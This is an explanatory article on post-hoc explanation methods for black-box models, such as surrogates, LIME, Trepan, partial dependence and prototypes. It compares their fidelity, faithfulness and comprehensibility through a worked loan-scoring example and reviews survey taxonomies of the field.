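# Post-hoc explanation methods for black-box models and their limits for users

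## Black-box models and explanations made after training

Post-hoc explanation methods describe the behavior of machine-learning models that people cannot follow directly. After a model is trained, a separate procedure produces an explanation without changing the model. The explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the original, an image with the decisive parts marked, a list of weights for the inputs, or a statement of what would have changed the outcome.

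Computer programs that explain their conclusions date back at least to the 1970s, when the medical system MYCIN had an explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Explaining opaque models became a research field in its own right around 2016. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, with its much-debated "right to explanation" for automated decisions. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, American lenders must be able to disclose up to four key factors that hurt a rejected consumer's credit score (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*). This is difficult if nobody at the bank understands the model that produces the score.

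### Predictors and black boxes

A predictor is a function that takes a set of features, the inputs that describe a case, and returns an outcome. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write it as b: Xᵐ → Y, where m is the number of features, Xᵐ is the space of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outcomes. A learning algorithm builds b from past cases with known outcomes, and b(x) is the prediction for a new case x.

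Consider a lender whose model uses three yes/no features: steady income (I), low debt (L) and a long time at the same address (T). Each takes the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes the score

f = 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.1·L + 0.3·I·L

and approves the loan if the score is 0.6 or more. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant.

| Steady income (I) | Low debt (L) | Long time at address (T) | Score | Decision |
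|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |

The lender collects T, but it has no effect on any score. Most of the difficulty comes from the last term of the formula, I·L, which equals 1 only for an applicant with both a steady income and low debt. Low debt therefore adds 0.1 to the score of someone without a steady income and 0.4 to the score of someone with one, so no single figure describes its contribution. An applicant with a steady income, without low debt, and with a long time at her address (I=1, L=0, T=1) scores 0.5, and the lender refuses her.

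Anyone can follow this model, so strictly speaking it is not a black box. If we hide the formula, it becomes one, and people can later check any explanation against the formula. Real models rarely allow this check. Even listing every case in a table soon becomes impractical. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features. If each feature were only a yes/no question, the table would have 8,388,608 rows.

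A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says this may be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Neural networks are the standard example of a function that is too complicated. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out, and the weights interact, so seeing them all does not help much. Secrecy is a practical problem in finance, where firms often buy their models from outside. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models.

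Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, draw each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce different outputs, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. Strictly speaking, such a model is a function from the input to a set of probabilities, and part of the reason for any particular answer is chance.

A model's opacity also depends on who is examining it. In Afroogh and colleagues' definition of a black box, developers may be unable to follow the computation, scientists may not know what theory, if any, underlies the patterns, and lay users may have no common-sense picture of the model.

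### Building a readable model or explaining an unreadable one

A developer can avoid the problem by training an interpretable model, one whose decision process is simple enough for a person to follow. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised types. But a model's size matters at least as much as its type. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a model "simulatable" if a person can think it through as a whole, so a rule system with too many rules doesn't qualify. *Methods Overview* would call only very short trees and very sparse linear regressions "entirely interpretable", if anything.

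An interpretable model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model that makes the decision, so it can misdescribe that model. Rudin argues that to some extent it must, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, defend approximation on pragmatic grounds. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the causal chain, but someone who only wants to anticipate what the model will do next may manage well with rough rules. I think both points hold, and they make the explanation's purpose the main consideration.

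Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, and a local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as the refused applicant's 0.5. Reading one as the other leads to mistakes. In the loan model, a figure for low debt that is right for applicants with a steady income is four times too large for applicants without one. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users drew conclusions about the whole model from local explanations.

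Methods also differ in the access they need. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. *Methods Overview* describes the general procedure, which is to sample some data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. For example, to test whether time at address matters, an analyst could shuffle those values among the applicants and score everyone again. No score from the loan model would change. Model-specific methods use the internals of one type of model, such as the gradients of a neural network, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. An outsider cannot apply these methods to a model whose owner keeps the internals secret.

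### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness and comprehensibility

Accuracy is a property of a predictor: how often its predictions match what really happened. Fidelity is a property of a surrogate model, a simpler model that someone has trained to imitate the black box, and measures how often the two give the same output. With b for the black box, c for the surrogate and y for the true outcome:

- accuracy of b = share of cases in which b(x) = y
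- fidelity of c = share of cases in which c(x) = b(x)

Fidelity does not take the true outcome into account, so a surrogate gets full credit for copying the black box's mistakes. Suppose a black box correctly predicts the outcomes of 75 out of 100 past loans, and a surrogate gives the same yes-or-no answer as the black box on 90 of the 100. The surrogate could be correct on as few as 65 loans or as many as 85, depending on how many of the ten loans they disagree on the black box got right.

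Davis and colleagues trained a neural network that reached 74.75% accuracy on the HELOC dataset. They also found one or two simple rules that reach 70–72% accuracy on the same dataset. The rules predict nearly as well as the network, but these figures don't show how often the rules and the network agree about the same applicant.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Inferring faithfulness from high fidelity requires assuming that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature. But two programs can both return 56 for 7 × 8, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up the answer in a stored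 table.

Rudin's example of the gap is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computes without it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that this is what happened. (Unequal effects on different groups would be a separate complaint, and could exist either way.)

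Comprehensibility is how well a given person can understand an explanation and use it correctly. Researchers have mostly estimated it from the explanation's size, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of rules. Guidotti and colleagues found no real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

An invented example shows how independent these last three properties are. A neural network uses only the amount and hour of card payments to flag possible fraud.

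- An analyst builds a surrogate from four thousand rules about shops and countries. It agrees with the network on 98 payments in 100, because shop and country happen to go along with amount and hour. This explanation has fidelity, but it uses the wrong features and nobody can take in four thousand rules.
- An engineer prints the weights of the network's first layer. The print-out is faithful as far as it goes, since the network really does multiply by those numbers. It yields no predictions to compare with the network's, and a customer could do nothing with it.
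- The bank tells customers that it flags payments from new cards. Everybody understands this and could apply it, and they would misjudge most payments, because the age of the card plays no part.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers use proxies because nobody can observe a large model's decision process directly. The results can vary across tasks and models. One common proxy is to delete the words that an explanation marks as most important and see whether the output changes. Asking users cannot replace such tests. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would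 be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

### Who wants an explanation, and of what

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that calling a system interpretable means little unless one says to whom. In their loan example, that could be the developers, the clerk who deals with the applicant, the senior staff who set the lending policy, the applicant, the people whose past records were used to train the model, or the financial regulator.

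Developers want to know whether the model works and how to improve it. The developer of the loan model would want to know that time at address has no effect, because the lender could then stop collecting it. Developers are also the main users of these methods. The interview study *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that local explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and rarely to end users.

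A domain expert, such as a loan officer or a doctor, wants to know whether to accept the model's output in a particular case. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) notes that such experts may not need to know how the model works technically and want explanations in the terms of their own field. Auditors and regulators look at many cases to see whether the model treats groups fairly and still works well in unusual conditions. Davis and colleagues propose fairness checks and stress tests with extreme inputs for this group. An auditor of the loan model might suspect that time at address counts against people who have recently moved. The auditor would want evidence about every applicant, which a local explanation of one refusal cannot provide.

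An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and probably what she could do about it. Liao and Varshney treat these as separate questions. In earlier work, Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, in nine categories. "Why this prediction?" calls for something like a list of feature weights, while "how could I get a different one?" calls for a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have produced another outcome. An account of the model's reasoning cannot answer questions in some of the categories, such as how well the model performs and what data it learned from.

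Martens and colleagues also distinguish between asking why the system denied someone credit, which is about the model, and asking why that person is not credit-worthy, which is about the world. Applicants can easily miss this difference, and a model that predicts well from convenient proxies may contain no answer to the second question. Applicants may also know nothing about lending or machine learning, and *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what such people want to know, argues that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

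A lender may prefer not to give applicants a full explanation. Tomsett and colleagues mention the worry that applicants who understand a model well could game it. Martens and colleagues point out that telling an applicant she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold.

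## How Guidotti and later authors classify the methods

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of methods for explaining black-box models without agreeing on what an explanation was. Some methods returned a set of rules, others a decision tree or a typical example. Guidotti and colleagues sorted this literature by the problem a method solves, the form of its explanation (which they call the explanator), the type of black box it can explain, and the type of data the black box takes in. Later authors keep much of this scheme but disagree about which criterion should come first, or propose additions.

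### Four problems

Three of the four problems start from a trained black box b. The other is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. In the table below, D is a dataset of past cases with their outcomes, F is the explanation method, L is a learning algorithm, and c is a model that people can understand. The function ε derives a readable explanation from c. The last column gives the number of methods in the survey's main table.

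| Problem | Formal statement | What a person receives | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | F(b, D) = c, then ε(c) = E | a set of explanations E covering all of c | 22 |
| Outcome explanation | F(b, D) = c, then ε(b, c, x) = e | an explanation e of the single prediction b(x) | 7 |
| Inspection | F(b, D) = v | a picture or text v about how b behaves | 13 |
| Transparent design | L(D) = c, then ε(c) = E or e | an explanation of c, which makes the decisions itself | 12 |

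Model explanation means finding a surrogate that imitates the black box on every input. For the loan model, the surrogate can be a single rule that approves applicants with a steady income and low debt and refuses all others. This rule matches the model's decisions for all eight kinds of applicant but does not reproduce its scores, so a reader would not learn that one refused applicant scored 0.5 and another 0.2.

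Outcome explanation means giving the reasons for one prediction. For the refused applicant with a steady income, a local surrogate might be "approve if debt is low". This rule matches the model for everyone with a steady income, but for only six of the eight kinds of applicant overall, because the model refuses people who have low debt but no steady income. The formal definition does not specify how far around x the surrogate has to agree with b, so each method needs its own definition of that range.

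Inspection produces no surrogate. Its output v is a chart or a description, which makes no predictions, so nobody can calculate its fidelity. Transparent design has no black box, so its 12 methods are not post-hoc, which leaves 42 post-hoc methods out of the 54.

In the survey's notation, a surrogate's fidelity compares its predictions Ȳ with the black box's predictions Ŷ. (At one point the preprint prints Ŷ for both, which makes the definition hard to follow.)

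Guidotti and colleagues set aside two practical complications because they found too little written about them. The first is that an outsider may have only a fixed list of past decisions and no way to query the black box with new cases. The second is that the outsider may not know all the features the model uses. For example, a lender could link an application to data bought elsewhere, and an explanation based on the application form would then leave out some of the data the model used.

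### What the 54 methods have in common

The survey distinguishes eight explanators, of which decision trees, decision rules and feature weights are the familiar ones. Saliency masks mark the decisive parts of an image or text. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes with the inputs, and partial dependence plots chart the output against one feature. Prototypes are typical examples, and neuron activation displays show which units of a neural network respond to an input.

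The usual form of explanation differs by problem. Of the 22 model-explanation methods, 19 return a tree or rules, and 21 work only on tabular data, where every case has the same list of features. Of the seven outcome-explanation methods, five produce saliency masks for images or text. All seven date from 2015 or later, whereas extracting rules from neural networks goes back to the 1990s. The distinction between explaining a model and explaining an outcome therefore partly reflects two generations of research on different kinds of data. Guidotti and colleagues remarked that local explanation was becoming the most studied problem.

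The main table lists only 12 of the 54 methods as model-agnostic. The real number is higher, because several methods designed for one type of model don't use its internals. Trepan, which builds a decision tree from a neural network's outputs, is an early example. The survey calls such methods generalizable. By contrast, an approach that measures distances between the trees of a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) depends on the model's internals, so it wouldn't work on a neural network.

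Guidotti and colleagues place some methods in categories that are hard to reconcile with their own definitions. They describe a method by Kononenko and a co-author as explaining individual predictions of any black box, yet they list it under transparent design. They list integrated gradients, which attributes a neural network's prediction to its input features, under inspection. Both would fit at least as well under outcome explanation, so a reader who searched the table only for that problem would miss them.

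### Partial dependence plots

Five of the 13 inspection methods use partial dependence. To compute it for low debt in the loan model, an analyst sets low debt to 1 for every applicant in the data, leaves the other features alone, scores everybody and takes the average. The analyst then does the same with low debt set to 0. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common:

- with low debt: (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.6
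- without low debt: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.35

The partial dependence of the score on low debt is the difference, 0.25. For a feature with many values, such as income in dollars, the analyst repeats the step for each value and joins the averages into a curve.

The change of 0.25 is an average of 0.4 for applicants with a steady income and 0.1 for those without one, so no applicant's score changes by that amount. The average also depends on who is in the data. If 80% of applicants had a steady income, the same model would give 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. A reader who treats the height of the curve as a fixed property of the model will therefore be wrong when the lender's mix of customers changes.

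A flat curve can also hide a feature's effect. The curve for time at address is flat at 0.475 because that feature has no effect, but a feature that raised the model's output by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half would also produce a flat curve.

Goldstein and colleagues addressed this in 2015 with individual conditional expectation plots, which draw one line per case instead of an average. For low debt, the loan model's lines form two groups, one rising from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other from 0.5 to 0.9. The analyst can infer from the different slopes that another feature is involved. Variable interaction networks, which Hooker introduced in 2004, show which one by charting how strongly features act together. For the loan model, they would link income with debt. Prospector lets the user vary one input of a single case and watch the prediction change. This suits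 the refused applicant, whose line runs from 0.5 to 0.9, better than an average does.

### Prototypes

A prototype is an object that represents a group of similar cases. It can be a real record, such as the one with the smallest total distance to the rest of its group, or an artificial one, such as the group's average. For handwritten digits, Bien and Tibshirani used three conditions to choose prototypes: every image should have a prototype of its own digit nearby, no image should have a prototype of a different digit nearby, and there should be as few prototypes as possible. One digit can have several prototypes because people write it in different ways, as they do with a seven.

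Kim and colleagues later developed MMD-critic, which adds criticisms, or cases that the prototypes represent badly. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) ran it on a standard collection of small photographs. The criticisms included many aeroplanes on a white background or with an unusual shape, so Bodria and colleagues concluded that most planes in the collection are passenger aircraft in the sky. This could warn a developer that a classifier might learn to recognise sky, but because MMD-critic examines only the data, it cannot show that any classifier did. Methods that choose prototypes by how a trained model groups its cases do describe the model, but they are rarer.

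As a prototype, the lender could show the refused loan applicant another refused applicant who, like her, has a steady income, lacks low debt, and has moved recently. She would learn that the lender treats similar people alike, but not which of the shared features led to the refusal, and she might blame her income. She would learn more from an approved applicant who differs from her only in debt. Guidotti and colleagues similarly suggested in 2018 that cases which nearly fit an explanation but have a different outcome can be more informative than the explanation itself. They added that researchers hardly ever look at such cases.

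### What the 2018 survey found about users

Guidotti and colleagues name three dimensions of interpretability: whether the explanation is global or local, how much time the user has to understand it, and how much expertise the user has. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while someone processing a loan can study a longer one. Domain experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a small one.

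They found little on either of these in the literature they reviewed. They could cite only three works that take the user's expertise into account, two of them from medicine. Nobody had measured reading time, and researchers used an explanation's size as a stand-in for its difficulty.

A model's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. A reader of an ordered rule list stops at the first rule that applies, so the list's total length overstates the work in most cases. The average number of conditions a reader has to check would be a fairer measure. Comparing trees with rules is harder still. The same model can often be written either way, and Guidotti and colleagues concluded that which form seems more complex can depend heavily on the reader. If experts do prefer a larger model, a measure that penalizes every added rule will steer developers away from what those experts want.

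Guidotti et al. concluded that nobody had seriously tried to quantify how comprehensible an explanation is to people. They thought such a measure would make most of the methods in their survey more useful in practice, and that it would have to include the user's expertise and available time.

### What later surveys add or dispute

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) found the survey useful for exploring possible designs but thought it subdivided techniques too finely for their purpose. In *Explaining Explanations*, they sorted methods for deep neural networks by what the explanation is about. Explanations of processing show why an input leads to an output, much like tracing a program's execution. Explanations of representation show what information the network holds, which is more like examining a program's data structures. The third category contains networks that developers train to produce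 their own explanations.

Guidotti and colleagues list partial dependence plots and displays of active neurons together under inspection. Gilpin and colleagues would separate them, because the plots describe a model's outputs while the displays describe a network's interior. They also put surrogates and saliency maps in one group, since both explain how a model processes data.

The advantage of their scheme is that each category has suitable tests. A developer can check a surrogate against the original model. To test a saliency map, the developer can cover parts of the image one at a time and see whether covering the marked parts changes the output most. To test a claim about what a neuron represents, the developer can, for example, check whether the neuron detects the supposed object in new images. However, the scheme barely covers tabular data, and therefore lending.

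Gilpin and colleagues also raise an ethical objection that the 2018 survey lacks. It is difficult to make an explanation both complete and easy to understand. They consider it unethical to give users a simplified description to increase their trust if the users cannot understand its limitations. They want systems to offer explanations at several levels of detail, and researchers to judge a method at all of them.

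Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add the audience to the definition of explainability, which they describe as what makes a model's functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. Under this definition, a linear regression can be transparent to a statistician but still need a post-hoc chart for someone else. They reviewed about 400 publications and matched nine goals of explainability to audiences. Fairness, for example, concerns regulators and the people a decision affects.

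The survey's count shows that researchers rarely had a definite audience in mind. For more than a hundred of the works, the goal is "informativeness", meaning information about the problem or the model's inner relations, and the survey lists everyone as the audience for it. The goal is trustworthiness in nine works and privacy in one. The survey's six types of post-hoc explanation (text, visual, local, by example, by simplification and by feature relevance) overlap because they mix the form of an explanation with its scope. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, counts as both a local explanation and a simplification.

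Bodria and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2018 survey, reorganized its classification by data type and then by kind of explanation. This helps readers who know what data they have and what they want to see. They also ran the methods, which the earlier survey had not done. On two tabular datasets with three models each, LIME's fidelity was between 0.96 and 0.999, but its faithfulness was between 0.03 and 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. They measured faithfulness by removing features one by one and checking whether the features rated important mattered most to the model's performance. Removal tests have their own problems, but a gap this large supports the earlier warning that a surrogate can copy a model's outputs without identifying what they depend on.

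Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 70 surveys and merged their categories. Their taxonomy follows the order of a project: defining the task and the model, choosing the properties of the explanation method, and choosing the measures for evaluating it. It is probably the best of these schemes for checking whether a developer has forgotten a technical requirement. They describe the 2018 survey as one of model-agnostic methods for tabular data, which is too narrow, because only 12 of its 54 methods are labelled model-agnostic and 14 work on images, text or any kind of data.

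By 2026 authors broadly agreed on how to classify the methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses four dimensions: global or local scope, dependence on the model, type of explanation, and whether the explanation arises as part of the model's own process or afterwards. It cites Speith's 2022 review of taxonomies among its sources. Other recent work is more specialised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers only methods that split one prediction into a sum of feature contributions. It compares them by their axioms, which are properties the contributions must have. For example, if a feature such as time at address has no effect, its contribution must be zero. The paper ends with a checklist for reporting results. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) draws on 30 surveys of the properties an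 explanation can have and examines which of them the law may require.

### Where SHAP and counterfactual explanations went

The main table of the 2018 survey omits two of the best-known approaches in use today, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. SHAP, published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The table does include methods closely related to both. Kononenko's method, listed under transparent design, also uses game theory. A 2017 method by Tolomei and colleagues finds changes to an input that turn a random forest's negative prediction into a positive one. Guidotti and colleagues list it under model explanation, with feature weights as its explanator.

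Later authors put SHAP in the same category but name that category differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it feature relevance, Bodria and colleagues call it feature importance, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls it feature attribution. For images, however, Bodria and colleagues list SHAP among the saliency maps, because the pixel weights, though calculated in principle the same way, are displayed as a heat map.

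The 2018 scheme had no natural place for counterfactual explanations, because its outcome explanations give the reasons for the prediction a person received, while a counterfactual explanation describes a different case in which the person would have received another prediction. Bodria and colleagues gave counterfactual explanations their own category for both tabular data and images, and *Fairness of Explanations* treats them as a separate family. By 2021 Schwalbe and Finzel could list seven surveys on counterfactual explanations alone.

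### Choosing a method for a particular person

Suppose the lender wants to explain the refusal to the applicant who has a steady income but not low debt. The data are tabular, she is asking about one prediction, and the lender bought the model from a firm that keeps its internals secret. Only two methods in the 2018 table meet these conditions, LIME and a system that returns rules. About a dozen methods in the tables of Bodria and colleagues do. Either set of tables saves the lender much of the work of finding a suitable method.

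A loan applicant and the loan officer who handles her application have the same data, the same closed model and the same prediction to explain. Scope, access and data type describe only this technical situation, so they lead to the same shortlist of methods for both people, even though the officer knows what each feature means and sees such cases every day, while the applicant may never have seen one before.

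Bodria and colleagues recommend feature weights for domain experts, who know the features, and consider rules, prototypes and counterfactual explanations better for ordinary users. For images, they think saliency maps, which mark the important pixels, help only experts who are checking a model, because people do not think in pixels. Under this advice, the officer would get a list of weights, and the applicant would get a rule and the change that would have led to approval. The advice is plausible, but it is their judgement, since their experiments measured fidelity, faithfulness, stability and running time and did not involve users. The explanations they prefer for ordinary users can also be slow to compute. On a simple set of handwritten digits, one contrastive method took about 580 seconds per explanation, while Grad-CAM, which produces a saliency map, took about a tenth of a second.

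The other surveys do not specify which type of explanation each audience should receive. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues match audiences to goals, but a goal such as fairness does not determine whether a regulator should receive rules or weights. Schwalbe and Finzel do not cover the background of the person receiving the explanation. They refer readers to several other works on that subject, including the 2018 survey, in which Guidotti and colleagues reported finding almost nothing on it.

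Choosing the right category of method still leaves open how to present the explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study of how to present statistical results to people without training in statistics. People estimated the outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when the results were given as probabilities, and in 46% when they were given as natural frequencies, such as "3 out of 100 people". A lender that chose the right kind of explanation could still confuse most of its applicants by writing the risk as "0.03".

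## Simpler models that imitate the black box

A lender that wants to give an applicant a rule or a short list of weights has to get it from a model that nobody can read. A common solution is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box either for all inputs (a global surrogate) or only near one case (a local surrogate).

### Building a global surrogate

The analyst collects inputs, which can be past or invented cases, and runs the black box on them. The analyst then trains a decision tree or a rule list on these inputs, using the black box's outputs as labels instead of the true outcomes. Finally, the analyst measures the surrogate's fidelity on inputs not used in training.

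For the loan model, the relabelled data contain eight kinds of applicant, two approved and six refused. If the analyst limits the tree to one question, it might be "approve if income is steady". This tree agrees with the model on six of the eight kinds, so its fidelity is 75%. It approves the other two kinds, which have a steady income but not low debt, while the model refuses them. The refused applicant belongs to one of these kinds, so the tree approves her. Adding a second question, about whether applicants with a steady income also have low debt, raises the fidelity to 100%.

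A fidelity of 75% means little here, because a tree with no questions that predicts refusal for everyone also reaches 75%. Fidelity also depends on the test data. If half of all applicants had a steady income and 80% of those had low debt, the one-question tree would reach 90% but still be wrong about the refused applicant.

There are also two perfect two-question trees, one starting with income and the other with debt. A reader who assumes the first question is the most important will draw a different conclusion from each. When the eight kinds are equally common, both questions are equally good starting points, so small chance differences in the sample determine which tree the analyst gets.

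### Trepan

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a neural network. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data because each question splits the examples into smaller groups, leaving very few for choosing the last questions. Trepan avoids this by generating more examples and using the network to label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

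Trepan invents examples by randomly drawing a value for each feature separately, from the values in the training data that fit the answers already given on the way down the tree. It can therefore produce an applicant who is 19 years old and has lived at the same address for 30 years, so the tree will partly reflect how the network treats people who cannot exist.

Trepan next extends the tree at the point where fidelity has most to gain. It gives each branch end the priority

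reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive there. In the one-question loan tree, half the cases arrive at "steady income" and the tree is right about half of those, so the priority is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other branch has priority 0, since the model refuses everyone in it. A question can also combine several conditions, such as "are at least two of these three true?". Growth stops when almost all cases at every branch end very probably belong to one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

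They tested Trepan on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the true outcomes.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Questions in Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
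| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On all four datasets, the tree trained to imitate the network predicted the true labels more accurately than the tree trained directly on those labels, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter data. A surrogate can therefore be a decent predictor. On the promoter data, however, the tree's predictions differed from the network's in about one case in seven.

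Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted the questions and conditions in each tree rather than asking people to read the trees. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 questions and Trepan's had 10, but Trepan's questions are longer, so the fairer comparison is 155 conditions against 36. On heart disease, Trepan's tree had slightly more conditions than C4.5's. They concluded that the extracted trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones.

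Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, object that users of a global surrogate cannot tell where it is faithful and so draw wrong conclusions. An analyst can partly fix this for a single known case by running the surrogate and the black box and checking whether they agree, although agreement alone does not mean the surrogate is faithful.

### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a model's behaviour near one case rather than the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoning that this behaviour may be simple even when the model is too complex to summarise overall. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited their work, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

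LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each copy, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. The alterations depend on the data. For text, LIME deletes words. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels. In a table, it replaces some values with others. The explanation for a case x is the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

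- f is the black box, here its score or probability and not only its yes-or-no decision.
- G is the set of permitted surrogates, usually linear models, and g is one of them.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of an altered copy z. It equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A small σ makes distant copies almost irrelevant.
- L is the surrogate's error, the sum of πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies.
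- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with at most K features and to infinity for longer ones, which amounts to a strict limit.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. It then fits the weights of the selected features by weighted least squares.

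Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A rough account of the model is enough for the developer in this example, because a single irrelevant word with a large weight is reason to investigate.

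To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues also trained classifiers simple enough that they knew which features mattered, at most ten per case. LIME found more than 90% of these features. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but it is harder to extend to complicated ones, because nobody knows for certain which features matter in them. Bodria and colleagues later got much lower faithfulness scores with their removal test.

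Ribeiro and colleagues identified two limits of their method. Highlighting patches of an image cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro". If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will be faithful there.

### LIME on the loan model

The loan model has only eight kinds of applicant, so LIME can use all of them, without sampling noise. The case to explain is the refused applicant, who has a steady income and has lived at her address for a long time but does not have low debt.

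If all eight count equally, the best linear surrogate is

g = 0.125 + 0.45·I + 0.25·L

and the weight for time at address is zero. The surrogate predicts 0.575 for the refused applicant, whose real score is 0.5. With the lender's threshold of 0.6, it reproduces all eight decisions.

Now suppose copies closer to the applicant count more. If a copy that differs from her in one feature has weight ρ, LIME's formula gives ρ² to a copy that differs in two and ρ³ to one that differs in all three. Let q = ρ/(1 + ρ), the share of the total weight on copies where any given feature has changed. The least-squares weights are then 0.3 + 0.3q for steady income and 0.4 − 0.3q for low debt.

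| Neighbourhood | ρ | Weight for steady income | Weight for low debt | Surrogate's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants equal | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| σ = 1.30 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.538 |
| σ = 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.508 |
| Extremely narrow | near 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.500 |

The ranking reverses at a width of about 0.79. LIME's default width, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives as ¾ of the square root of the number of features, is 1.30 here, and income still appears more important at that width.

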